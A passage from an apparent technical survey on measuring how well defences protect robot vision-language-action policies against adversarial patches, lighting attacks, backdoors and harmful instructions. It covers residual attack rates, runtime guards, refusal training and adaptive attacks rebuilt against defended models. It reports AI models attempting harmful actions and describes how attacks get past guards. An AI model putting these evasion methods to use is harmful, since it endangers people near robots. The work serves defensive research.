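The raw residual rate counts every failure during an attack, whatever the cause, which makes it the right measure for someone who has to rely on the robot while it is under attack. The excess subtracts the failures that would have happened without the attack, so it better measures what the attacker achieves.

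The meaning of the excess depends on the baseline. Any patch covers part of the image, and that alone can make a policy fail. Before the retraining, a random patch raised the failure rate on Spatial from 14.1% to 34.8%, which accounts for 20.7 of the 85.9 points that EDPA added. The retraining cut the random patch's effect to 1.5 points but left 20 points that came from EDPA's particular pattern. *Hidden in Plain Sight* found a smaller effect of the same kind in π0-FAST, where a harmless patch raised the average failure rate from 14.5% to 20.8%.

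The excess also cannot be larger than the policy's success rate without an attack. The retrained OpenVLA fails 49% of Long runs with no patch, so an attack can add at most 51 points. EDPA's patch eliminated 83% of the successes on Long and 66% of those on Goal, but the excess makes Goal look like the more vulnerable suite, because the patch added 51.1 points there and 42.2 on Long.

*TrustVLA* (2026), a study of a defence against backdoors, uses this share of success lost as its residual ASR. It sets negative values to zero, on the grounds that a policy that seems to do better under attack is probably just lucky. That is reasonable for a single result but biases an average upward. If an attack has no effect, chance will make some measured differences positive and some negative, and setting the negative ones to zero leaves an average above zero.

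#### Counting only runs that succeed when clean

Another approach is to run the policy from the same starting state with and without the attack, and keep only the pairs in which the run without the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is then the share of those pairs in which the attacked run failed.

Separate totals for clean and attacked runs aren't enough to calculate this number. In 1,000 matched pairs on Spatial with the retrained policy and the EDPA patch, about 179 clean runs would fail and 821 would succeed, while 394 attacked runs would fail. If every starting state that failed when clean also failed under attack, the patch turned 215 of the 821 successes into failures, or 26.2%. If all 179 succeeded under attack, all 394 failures came from the 821, or 48.0%. Finding the true figure within that range requires the paired records.

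*DMT-Attack* (2026), which tests natural-looking textures as attacks on two policies, reports paired results. Across its eight combinations of policy and task suite, the policies succeeded without the attack in 202 of 240 test runs. In one combination they did so in only 18 of 30, so each of those 18 runs changes the attack success rate by almost 6 percentage points.

The runs that remain may also be unusual. In *Not What You Asked For* (2026), the attacker put stickers with misleading words in a simulated home to make a household robot pick up the wrong object. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of eligible episodes, but only 59 of 1,199 episodes (about 5%) were eligible. Without the attack, the robot had completed its task in 10 of those and part of the task in the other 49. It could be easier or harder to fool in the ineligible episodes.

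Excluding starting states where the clean run fails does not remove all ordinary failures either. Suppose a policy has a 17.9% chance of failing in every run, whatever the scene, and the attack does nothing. Among the starting states where the clean run succeeded, 17.9% of the attacked runs would still fail, so the attack would appear to have a 17.9% success rate. Testers can detect this by running each starting state twice without the attack and checking how often a success is followed by a failure.

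#### Relative reduction and recovery

The relative reduction is the drop in the attack's success rate due to the defence, as a share of its original value. A fall from 60% to 6% and a fall from 10% to 1% are both 90% reductions, but the first policy still fails six times as often as the second.

The recovery fraction instead asks how much of the lost performance the defence restored. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that predict how a robot's environment will change, defines it as

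(defended performance − attacked performance) / (clean performance − attacked performance),

where both performances with the word "attacked" and "clean" belong to the undefended model, and "defended" means under attack with the defence on. A value of 0 means the defence did not help, 1 means it restored clean performance, and a negative value means it made things worse. On Spatial, EDPA reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 85.9% to zero and the retraining brought it back to 60.6%, so the recovery fraction is 60.6 / 85.9 = 70.5%.

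Retraining lowered the policy's clean success rate by 3.8 points, to 82.1%, so this defence could have reached 100% recovery only if the defended policy did better under attack than without it. If a study used that lower rate in the denominator, the recovery fraction would rise to 73.8%, and a defence that damaged ordinary performance would look better as a result.

A defence can recover most of the task success lost to an attack and still leave the robot failing often. *RECLAIM* (2026) reports that finding and masking patches raised task success under UADA from zero to 52.92%, recovering 76.97% of the loss. From these figures, the undefended policy's success rate with no patch works out to about 69%. With the defence, the robot still failed in 47% of attacked runs.

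*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) measures another kind of recovery. It removes the patch partway through a run and measures how often the policy can still finish the task from wherever the arm has ended up. It compares these runs with controls that had no patch, a random patch, or action errors of similar size. A policy could do well on this measure and badly on the recovery fraction, because the arm has no chance to recover while the patch stays in view.

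### Policies that break the measures

The table uses some unusual policies to show what each measure leaves out. Its rates are invented and measure unsafe events, not task failures. Each pair gives the rate without an attack, then the rate with one.

| Defended policy | Before the defence | After the defence | Raw residual rate | Excess | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 2%, 60% | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0 points | 100% |
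| Equally unsafe with and without an attack | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30% | 0 points | 0% |
| Unsafe only because of its defence | 0%, 0% | 5%, 5% | 5% | 0 points | Undefined |

The excess over the clean rate is zero for all three policies because an attacker gains nothing against them. It therefore doesn't distinguish the useless policy from the two dangerous ones.

The policy that never moves has a perfect safety record in this table, and only its task success rate of zero shows that it is useless. Its attack success rate depends entirely on how that rate is defined. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues use three definitions: the share of runs in which the task fails, the share in which the arm stays still throughout, and the share in which the robot carries out the attacker's chosen actions. A motionless arm would score 100% on the first two and 0% on the third, provided the chosen actions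 involve movement. Under the definition in *TrustVLA*, it would score 0%, the best possible result, because it has no successes that an attack could turn into failures.

The second policy is unsafe in 30% of runs, with or without an attack. The raw rate shows this, but a rate that counted only runs that were safe without an attack might not. That rate would be 0% if the same scenes always led to harm, and 30% if harm occurred at random, independently in each run.

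The third might have a runtime guard that sometimes halts the arm in mid-air and makes it drop a glass. If false alarms make this equally common without an attack, subtracting the defended policy's clean rate cancels out the damage. Subtracting c₀, the clean rate before the defence, from a₁ instead counts the damage, giving 5% − 0% = 5 points. The relative reduction is undefined because it divides by an attack success rate of zero.

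Real defences can have side effects like this. In *RECLAIM*, turning the defence on lowered task success by 8.75 percentage points with a plain grey patch that was not optimised to cause errors, but by only 1.25 points with no patch. Lower task success does not necessarily mean harm, but testing on clean images or against real attacks would not have revealed the larger drop.

### Residual risk is a different quantity

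Engineers who assess machines use the similar term "residual risk". The machinery safety standard ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures. Harm means physical injury or damage to health, so a robot that smashes an unattended wine bottle causes no harm under this standard, although many robot studies would count the event as unsafe.

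A draft revision by ISO (2025) breaks the probability of harm into people's exposure to the hazard, the probability that a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A residual ASR helps estimate only the probability of the hazardous event, and only when an attack is under way. It doesn't measure how often people attack the robot, who is nearby, or how badly they could be hurt.

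These factors can reverse a ranking. Suppose robot A moves foam blocks in a fenced area and has a residual ASR of 10%. Robot B carries boiling water in a shared kitchen and has a residual ASR of 1%. If each faces 50 attacks a year, A has five unsafe events and B has half of one on average. Now suppose that somebody is within reach in 1% of A's events and 60% of B's, and that half of those people get out of the way. The expected number of injuries is

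- 50 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.025 a year for A
- 50 × 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.15 a year for B.

Robot B injures people six times as often as Robot A, even though its attack success rate (ASR) is a tenth as high, and the injuries it causes are probably worse. B's true injury rate could be even higher, because an attacker might wait until somebody is standing next to it.

Accidents without an attacker also count towards residual risk. If robot B does 10,000 ordinary runs a year and spills the water in 0.1% of them, it causes ten spills a year, compared with half a spill from attacks. The most effective way to make this kitchen safer would be to improve the policy's ordinary behaviour, even if its residual ASR stayed the same.

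ISO also distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the residual risk after the user adds measures such as training and supervision. A fence that keeps people away from the arm can greatly reduce the residual risk after the user's measures without changing how often an attack makes the arm swing.

The draft treats a cybersecurity breach as a possible trigger of hazardous events, not as a new hazard. This description fits attacks on a robot policy well, because the boiling water was dangerous before anyone taped a patch to the counter. The 2010 edition remains in force for now. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, the second draft failed a vote in late 2025, and a third, published in August 2026, treats breaches the same way.

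The standard also calls for designers to check whether a protective measure creates new hazards, as a guard does when it makes the arm drop a glass. The draft requires them to consider the most severe harm that could realistically occur, even if it is unlikely. An average ASR can hide such a case. If an attack makes a robot knock over plastic cups in 10% of runs in nine scenarios and spill boiling water on someone in 2% of runs in a tenth scenario, the average is 9.2%. A defence that halved the number of knocked-over cups would cut the average to 4.7% without making the scalding any less likely.

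## Why a defended policy can still be driven unsafe

An average can hide rare but severe harm in training as well as in test results. A developer who limits a policy's average harm may leave a few situations in which the policy is very dangerous, and an attacker can look for them. Attacks also get past defences because the training missed states that the robot later reaches or taught the policy to ignore useful information, because the model doesn't recognise a hazard, or because a runtime guard reacts too late or not at all. Developers have at least a partial answer to each problem.

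### Limits on average harm

SafeVLA, the constrained reinforcement learning method, keeps a policy's expected cost C(θ) at or below a limit b. The expected cost is an average over the starting states in training and the chance events in each run, so a policy can meet the limit and still be dangerous in a few states.

Suppose the limit is 0.1, and the policy incurs no cost from 99% of starting states but a cost of 10 from the other 1%. Its expected cost is

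0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1,

which meets the limit exactly. The dangerous 1% might be the layouts in which a kettle stands just behind the cup. An attacker who puts the kettle there every time raises the expected cost to 10, a hundred times the limit, without changing the policy. If every such run contains an unsafe event, the attack success rate (ASR) is 1% when layouts are random and 100% when the attacker chooses them.

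More training would not fix this, because the penalty on violations grows only while the average cost is above the limit. A stricter limit of 0.01 would still allow a cost of 10 from one starting state in a thousand. Even a limit of zero applies only to the states that occur in training. If no training scene has a knife lying on a cup, the average cost does not measure what the policy does in that situation.

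*SafeDojo* (2026) shows that a policy can meet a safety limit in training and still behave unsafely in tests. The method trains a policy inside a video model that predicts what the robot's camera will show. It scores each run by averaging the 16 highest predicted probabilities of hitting an obstacle, and it requires the mean score across runs to stay below 0.2. The trained policy's mean was 0.101, about half the limit. In a simulated test with the same initial safety weight, however, the policy completed 74% of runs but only 58% without a collision. The paper notes that meeting the limit on predicted scores does not show that the policy will meet the original constraint once deployed.

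The same study re-ran SafeVLA on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles. Starting from a policy trained on collision-free demonstrations, SafeVLA raised the share of runs that finished the task without a collision from 39% to 45%. Among the runs that finished the task, the share with a collision fell from 25% to 17%, but it was still 36% on the Object suite. These gains are much smaller than the 83.58% cost reduction in SafeVLA's own tests, although the robots, tasks and measures all differ.

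#### Judging a run by its worst moment

A constraint on the worst moment of a run addresses the problem more directly than a constraint on the average. *ShieldVLA* starts from a safety margin ℓ(s), which is negative in a violation. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over policies of min over t of γᵗℓ(sₜ).

The minimum finds the worst moment of a run that starts in s, and the maximum finds the policy that makes that moment least bad. The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives later moments less weight. If V(s) is negative, every policy that starts in s eventually breaks the rule. Control engineers call this reachability analysis.

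For example, a run with margins of 5, 4, −1 and 6 cm has an average margin of 3.5 cm, but it contains a violation because the minimum is −1 cm.

ShieldVLA trains a second network, the critic, to estimate this value for each observation and action. During training, the policy learns only from the task reward when the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and otherwise learns only to raise the predicted safety value. A vision-language model produces the margins by scoring each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The critic does not run alongside the deployed policy.

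The researchers compared the method with SafeVLA in five simulated tests. In the table below, a safe success is a run that reaches the goal with no violation.

| Test | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA | Cost per run, SafeVLA | Cost per run, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car steering around obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
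| Household robot, navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching objects | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA did better on both measures in every test. Its published average cost reduction is 57%, but in these figures the five reductions average 47%, and the total cost across the tests fell by 55%.

The remaining costs are far from zero, and errors in the critic account for only part of them. In the car test, a version of the critic that was given the exact distance to each obstacle still left an average cost of 1.13.

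This method also still relies partly on averages, because training adjusts how strongly it pushes towards safety by comparing the average cost per run with a budget, much as SafeVLA does. The critic also has to encounter dangerous states to learn about them, which the paper lists as a limitation where unsafe events are very rare. The kettle layouts are rare, dangerous states of this kind.

ShieldVLA's safety degraded less than SafeVLA's when the scene looked different from training. When the researchers changed the obstacles' colour in the wheeled-robot test, SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to 22.6, while ShieldVLA's rose from 6.9 to 7.8. Nobody chose those colours to cause harm, so the result gives little evidence about deliberate attacks.

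### States that training missed

A policy can learn not to start a forbidden task without learning to stop one already under way. Liu and colleagues separate these two skills with a takeover test, in which a retrained policy replaces the original one partway through a forbidden task. The retrained policy took over either ten control steps after the gripper first started to close or halfway between that point and the end of the task.

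Something similar could happen outside a test. A person might cancel an instruction while the arm is carrying a bottle, or an attack might steer the arm for a few seconds before a defence responds.

The researchers compared seven ways to suppress a task. The table averages the three LIBERO suites they used, with equal weight. Physical incidents include the robot dropping a held object and other objects falling.

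| Method | What the training does | Forbidden task completed from the start | Completed after takeover | Physical incidents after takeover | Success on permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Nothing | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Gradient ascent | Pushes actions away from the forbidden demonstrations | 1.1% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
| GradDiff | The same, plus practice on permitted tasks | 0% | 11.7% | 27.5% | 40.4% |
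| NPO-RT | Marks the forbidden actions as dispreferred, plus practice on permitted tasks | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| RMU | Scrambles the model's internal representation of the task | 39.9% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 97.5% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | Teaches the arm to return to its home position | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| VLA-Forget | Edits parts of the model in stages | 0.4% | 30.9% | 20.3% | 72.9% |
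| SAFI | Teaches the arm to hold still | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 94.6% |

In an ordinary test, NPO-RT almost never completes the forbidden task from the start, and it keeps all its permitted skills. After a takeover, however, it finishes the forbidden task in nearly a third of runs. Gradient ascent suppresses the forbidden task, but it does so by destroying every permitted skill as well.

The averages also hide some extreme results. When it ran from the start, the policy with refusal fine-tuning never turned on a stove, but it did so in 97.5% of early takeovers and in every later one. When it took over partway through placing a bottle, it never finished the placement, but 65% of the later takeovers ended in a physical incident. A test that counted only completed tasks would rate all of those bottle runs as safe.

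On the Object suite, every incident with the original policy came in a successful run that ended with the item touching the basket, so some of these incidents were probably ordinary releases that met the definition of a drop.

#### Evidence that missing states are the cause

The stove result suggests that a defended policy can still be driven unsafe when the takeover comes later in the task than the stops it practised in training. For refusal fine-tuning, the researchers interrupted demonstrations and showed the arm returning home. In the stove task, the typical interruption came before the later takeover point, so the policy had little practice at stopping from there. In the placement tasks, the typical interruption came after the takeover point, and the policy finished almost none of those tasks.

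A controlled comparison of two versions of SAFI gives stronger evidence. One version learned to hold still using only examples from before the gripper first closed. The other used the same number of examples, drawn from the whole of each demonstration. Both prevented the forbidden task from a normal start, so a test that always begins there could not reveal the difference between them. After a takeover, the first version completed the task in 100% of Spatial runs and 98.7% of Object runs, and the second in 0.6% of each.

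The same problem affects image defences. In the EDPA experiment, retraining OpenVLA on one kind of patch protected it less well against a kind it had not been trained on.

#### Blocking the attacker's goal without preventing harm

Liu and colleagues also tested the methods against a backdoor that made the policy carry a particular box to a chosen part of the table whenever it saw the box. The backdoored policy did this in 87.5% of takeovers. NPO-RT cut the figure to zero, but 22.5% of its runs still had a physical incident, and in every run the arm received commands at the limit of what its controller would accept. Gradient ascent also cut the figure to zero, but 40% of its runs had an incident, slightly more than the 37.5% for the original backdoored policy.

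Both methods have a residual attack success rate (ASR) of zero if success means reaching the attacker's chosen goal, but 22.5% and 40% if it means causing any physical incident. SAFI and RMU scored zero under both definitions.

#### How SAFI works, and what gets through

SAFI, short for State-Aware Fallback Imitation, relabels every moment of the forbidden demonstrations with a command to hold still. Training gives these examples the same weight as the demonstrations of permitted tasks. After a takeover, the held object ended up an average of 3.1 cm from where it had been, compared with 28.7 cm under the original policy.

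Nearly all of the remaining 1.3% comes from one task, in which the arm moves a bowl from between a plate and a small dish onto the plate. SAFI completed this task in 27.5% of later takeovers. When the simulation ran twice as long, that figure rose to about 37.5%, and the share of runs in which the gripper was still touching the bowl at the end fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, as the policy slowly lost its grip. An attacker who could choose the task and the moment would therefore succeed far more often than 1.3% of the time.

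Holding still is not always safe. A robot holding a paper towel over a lit burner, for example, would need a different response. The researchers kept only tasks in which a scripted hold prevented both the forbidden outcome and any physical incident. The results come from simulation with a single training seed, so it is unclear how much they would vary with retraining. All the takeovers began from successful runs of the original policy, but an attack could leave the arm somewhere that no successful run goes.

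### Defences that teach a shortcut

Training can make a policy resist an attack for the wrong reason. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) introduces FLARE, a framework for finding the most disruptive settings for a coloured spotlight shining on the robot's workspace. SmolVLA, a small open-source VLA, normally succeeded in 81.2% of Spatial runs, 89.4% of Object runs and 58.4% of Long runs, but it failed every run under the spotlight.

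The usual remedy is data augmentation, which trains the policy on altered copies of the images paired with the original correct actions. The researchers randomly changed the hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images. The policy's success rates under the spotlight rose to 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2%, close to its results under normal light.

The researchers then removed all colour from the camera images. The table gives the success rates with no spotlight.

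| Suite | Original policy, colour | Original policy, greyscale | Augmented policy, colour | Augmented policy, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Object | 89.4% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| Long | 58.4% | 0% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The augmented policy did equally well with and without colour, so it had apparently stopped using colour. Random changes of hue had made colour unreliable during training, and LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to choose between objects of the same shape by colour alone. Ignoring colour therefore barely lowered the policy's benchmark score.

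Augmentation reduced success more on a real arm. The robot had to pick up a red or a blue ball, as instructed, and the balls were otherwise identical. Under normal light, the policy trained without augmentation succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the augmented one in 48.8%, with 80 trials each. The augmented policy grasped the wrong ball in 37 of its 41 failures, so it chose the correct ball about as often as it would have by chance.

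This experiment measures task failure, and grasping the wrong ball is harmless. The same fault could cause harm if a robot had to tell juice from cleaning fluid in bottles that differ only in the colour of their caps. The defence would then have lowered the attack's success rate but made the robot more dangerous when it isn't under attack. Tests without an attack reveal this only if some of their tasks depend on information the defence may have discarded.

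#### Keeping the hue fixed

The proposed fix, ChromaGuard, varies the saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images but not their hue, so colour stays informative during training even though the lighting changes. The researchers tested it on SmolVLA and π0.5, again with the red and blue balls.

| Policy | Training images | Success, normal light | Success, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
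| SmolVLA | Unaltered | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA | All properties varied | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA | ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5 | Unaltered | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| π0.5 | All properties varied | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| π0.5 | ChromaGuard | 51.3% | 55.0% |

The repair worked very well for SmolVLA. It also did best when the balls were red and pink, which are harder to tell apart, with success rates of 82.5% under normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight.

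The repair helped π0.5 much less. Under normal light, all its failures with ChromaGuard involved the wrong ball, so it was still choosing more or less at random. The new training kept colour informative, but π0.5 did not learn to use it. ChromaGuard's advantage over ordinary augmentation was about 8 points under the spotlight and 11 under normal light, and each rate has a margin of error of about 11 points. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the repair helped less because of how π0.5 was originally trained.

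The attack tests also covered only fixed lights. They did not include lights that change during a run or respond to the robot's movements.

### Hazards the model does not recognise

A model that refuses dangerous tasks still has to recognise that a task is dangerous. Robocurve, a company that studies robot safety, tested this in an experiment called RoboSpoof. According to ASCII.jp (2026), five general-purpose AI models controlled a pair of robot arms using camera images. The team told them to do five hazardous tasks, one of which was to stab an object on the table, which was a doll. The models received the original image, a blurred one, or one in which an apple replaced the doll.

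Each condition had 300 trials across the five models and five tasks. The models attempted the harmful action in 81 trials with the original images (27%), 263 with the blurred images (88%) and 291 with the altered images (97%). These figures count attempts, so they don't show how often the arms would have completed the action.

The 97% result with altered images is weaker evidence about the models' judgement than it appears. Stabbing an apple is reasonable, and a model that receives only a picture of an apple cannot detect the doll. The result does show that a model can reliably refuse unsafe actions only if its camera feed is accurate.

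The blurred images are a better test of judgement because blurring removes information without replacing it with something false. A cautious model could stop and ask what it was about to stab. Instead, the attempts more than tripled. The models apparently went ahead unless they had clear evidence of danger.

Even with clear images, the models attempted more than a quarter of the harmful tasks. The published totals combine all five models, so the weakness could be moderate in all of them or severe in only one or two.

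#### Words, images and context

In *HazardArena*, Chen and colleagues measured recognition directly by asking Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, to judge from the instruction and the camera image whether a task was unsafe. If the model judged the task unsafe, a safety layer would replace the robot's action with a command to hold still. The table shows the share of unsafe tasks the model caught and the share of safe tasks it wrongly flagged.

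| Type of hazard | Unsafe tasks caught | Safe tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The model missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. Putting things in a bin is usually harmless, and the model may have missed these hazards because the harm depends on what the object is worth to its owner. The average detection rate across the seven hazard types is 77%, but this layer would not stop an attacker who asked the robot to throw out jewellery.

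The judge also relied heavily on the instruction. In a separate comparison, it caught 92% of unsafe tasks from the instruction alone but only 24% from the image alone. With both, it caught 83% and raised fewer false alarms than with the instruction alone. This reliance is a weakness when the instruction seems harmless and only the image shows the danger, as with an instruction to stab "the object on the table".

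A robot policy's knowledge of a hazard also does not necessarily affect its movements. After training on safe tasks only, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of their unsafe counterparts. It came close to irreversible harm in 61% of the unsafe runs, for example by bringing an object right up to an electrical socket. Many of the unsafe runs that ended without harm therefore did so through clumsiness rather than caution. The researchers suspect that training on actions can suppress the safety knowledge in the underlying vision-language model, or leave it unconnected to movement, but they did not test this.

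#### Training the policy to refuse

The best defence result here comes from adding *HazardArena*'s refusal demonstrations to π0's training. In simulation, this cut π0's completion of unsafe tasks from 33% to 4% and its near-completions from 61% to 6%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%.

The effect was even larger on a real Franka arm. Chen and colleagues ran five unsafe tasks 100 times each, using a soft mannequin in place of a baby. π0 completed the unsafe task in 198 of the 500 trials before the refusal training and in 2 afterwards. Average success on the safe tasks changed little, from 46.0% to 47.4%.

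This shows that a policy can learn to refuse without becoming useless. It doesn't show that the policy understands danger in general, because the refusals came from the same kind of scenario as the tests. The remaining failures in simulation were concentrated in pairs of tasks that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. The policy did much better with hazards that have an obvious sign, such as an electrical socket, so it may have learned another shortcut, which is to refuse when it encounters a socket.

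Refusal training would also offer little protection against a false camera image. A policy that has learned never to stab a doll can still stab one if the camera image shows an apple in its place.

### Guards that catch only some attacks

A runtime guard can stop a robot even when the policy has learned nothing about safety. The *RedVLA* guard of Zhang and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks it was trained on, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two tasks it was not trained on.

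If a guard prevents a fraction d of the unsafe outcomes that would otherwise occur, then

residual ASR = ASR without the guard × (1 − d).

Solving for d shows that the guard prevented about 65% of the unsafe outcomes on the familiar tasks and about 52% on the new ones.

The guard did somewhat better in tests on recorded runs. With a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 10% of safe runs, it identified 73.4% of unsafe runs on familiar tasks and 69.1% on new ones. Its prevention rates in live tests were about 8 points lower on familiar tasks and 17 points lower on new ones. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, which the researchers set differently for the live tests. Timing is another likely cause, because an alarm that sounds after the gripper has closed on the knife can count as a correct detection but comes too late to prevent the grasp. Even a prompt alarm takes some time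 to work, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm in a tenth of a second.

#### The cost of a more sensitive guard

Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more attacks, but it would also stop more harmless runs. Suppose a robot does 10,000 ordinary runs a year and faces 50 attacks that would each cause harm without a guard. A guard that catches 73.4% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would detect about 37 of the attacks and raise 1,000 false alarms, or about 27 for every real one. People working with the robot may well turn the sensitivity down or switch the guard off.

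The threshold may also suit new tasks less well. Zhang and colleagues set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method for controlling the error rate, at a nominal level of 5%. The method works as intended only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The guard also reduced ordinary task success more on the new tasks, by 10 points compared with 4. If false alarms caused most of the lost successes, the guard was both missing more attacks and interrupting more harmless work on the new tasks. But there were only two new tasks, so this pattern could easily be specific to them.

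Developers train the guard on examples of unsafe runs, so they can keep adding more as testers find new hazards. That should help with similar hazards, but it doesn't show how well the guard would work against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

#### Guards that fail for different reasons

Developers can also combine several guards. Suppose a second guard were as good as the first on the familiar tasks, so that each missed about 34.5% of unsafe outcomes. If their misses were independent, about 12% of unsafe outcomes would get past both, and the ASR would fall from 90.9% to about 11%. If they always missed the same runs, the ASR would stay at 31.4%, the same as with one guard.

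The benefit of using several guards depends on how different they are. Two guards that rely on the same camera could both fail when somebody tampers with the image. A guard that uses joint or force sensors has a better chance of catching what a camera-based guard misses.

A more radical option is to stop relying on an AI model's judgement to prevent the most serious harms. In Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher argues for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, along with a physical emergency brake. Such a zone could protect a person even if the policy mistook them for something else, provided a separate, reliable sensor detected where they were. It would not stop the robot from putting a phone on a hot cooktop or throwing away a ring, because those harms depend on what the objects are rather than where the arm goes.

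## Fixed attacks and attacks rebuilt against the defended policy

Many tests of a defence use a fixed attack, which testers prepare without access to the defended policy and reuse unchanged. In an adaptive test, testers use what they know about the defence to rebuild the attack against the defended policy. The two tests can give very different residual attack success rates (ASRs) for the same policy.

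### One defence, two residual rates

The clearest demonstration comes from image recognition rather than robotics. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models that interpret infrared images in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*. Their patch is a grid of curved lines. A person can wear it under a jacket as cold strips, which stand out in infrared. The attack succeeds if the model labels the person as anything else, such as a zebra or a giraffe.

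A program found the pattern by keeping 50 candidates, altering and recombining them over 100 rounds, and favouring those that moved the model's internal representation of the image furthest from its usual representation of a person. The program needed access to the image's representation but not to the model's weights.

As a defence, they fine-tuned the model on images containing randomly distorted versions of the patch. They tested the fine-tuned model with the original patch, then optimised the patch again, this time against the fine-tuned model.

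| Model | Patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Original | 94.33% |
| Fine-tuned | Original | 15.33% |
| Fine-tuned | Rebuilt | 78.00% |

Fine-tuning seems to have cut the attack success rate by 84% when the original patch was used. The cut was 17% when the patch was rebuilt against the fine-tuned model, because the model had mostly learned to resist the original pattern.

Hu and colleagues also tried two defences that repair the image before the model receives it. Against the original patch, these left ASRs of 45.33% and 24.67%. These results don't show that repair is safer than fine-tuning, because the 78.00% ASR for fine-tuning comes from a rebuilt patch, which is a harder test. Hu and colleagues report no rebuilt patch for the repair defences.

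### Why a fixed attack gives only a lower bound

Let 𝒜 be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let α(A) be the true probability that attack A succeeds against the defended policy. The argument has three premises:

1. The threat model allows many attacks, for example any printed patch that covers up to 5% of the image.
2. The fixed attack, A₀, is one of them.
3. The attacker can use any attack in the set and wants the one most likely to succeed.

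The attacker's best possible success rate is therefore

α* = max α(A) over all A in 𝒜,

and since A₀ is in 𝒜, it follows that α(A₀) ≤ α*.

The second premise fails if the testers' patch covers 10% of the image but the threat model allows only 5%. The third fails if the attacker cannot find a better attack. The inequality applies to true rates, so a measured rate can still exceed α* by chance or because the judge wrongly flags safe runs.

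This argument does not establish how large the gap is. The gap is large only if training protects a policy much better against the attacks used in training than against others the attacker could find, which is an empirical question. In the infrared experiment, the measured gap was about 63 percentage points.

The true gap may be larger, because the rebuilt patch is only one member of 𝒜 and a better search might have found a pattern that works more than 78% of the time. An adaptive test therefore also gives a lower bound, though usually a much tighter one than a fixed attack does.

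An upper bound requires a mathematical proof that no allowed attack can succeed more often. Wang and colleagues mention one attempt for vision-language-action models (VLAs), CertVLA, which repeatedly masks parts of the image and checks whether the resulting actions agree. This is slow because the model has to run several times for each decision. Such a proof also covers only the attacks it assumes, so a guarantee about patches would not cover a knife on a cup.

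### Attackers who do not adapt

Many real attackers will probably never rebuild their attacks against the defended policy. Somebody might download an adversarial patch, print it and tape it to a table without knowing which policy controls the robot. Wang and colleagues designed their guard against a similar attacker, who has a public model but not the deployed policy's weights or private training data.

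Access to the deployed policy makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues tested patches on an undefended OpenVLA-OFT. On the Goal suite, a patch computed from the deployed policy made 80.8% of runs fail, and one computed from the public base model made 32.8% fail. With no patch, 2.8% failed.

A fixed-attack rate is therefore valid as a narrower measure of how often attacks already in circulation would work against this policy. It becomes misleading when a paper assumes an attacker with full access to the defended policy but tests only an attack made without that access.

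If a fraction q of attackers use a rebuilt attack, the overall success rate is

(1 − q) × fixed rate + q × rebuilt rate.

With the infrared figures, the overall rate would be 21.6% if one attacker in ten used the rebuilt patch, and 46.7% if half of them did.

q may not stay low even if few people have the skill to rebuild an attack, because once one person publishes a rebuilt patch, anybody can print it. Keeping the deployed policy secret may not keep q low either, because an attacker could apply a published defence to a public model, rebuild the patch against that copy and hope that it transfers to the deployed policy.

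### Defences that looked strong until somebody adapted

Researchers first learned this with image classifiers. Most attacks on them follow the gradient, which shows how each small change to the pixels would affect the model's output. Some defences stopped these attacks by making the gradient useless, without making the model any more robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks worked around the obfuscation, for example by replacing the part of the defence that blocked gradients with a smooth approximation. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

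Two years later, many researchers were running adaptive tests of their own defences, but the tests were often weak. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences, most of which had already undergone some kind of adaptive test. They tailored each attack to the defence because no standard procedure worked on all of them.

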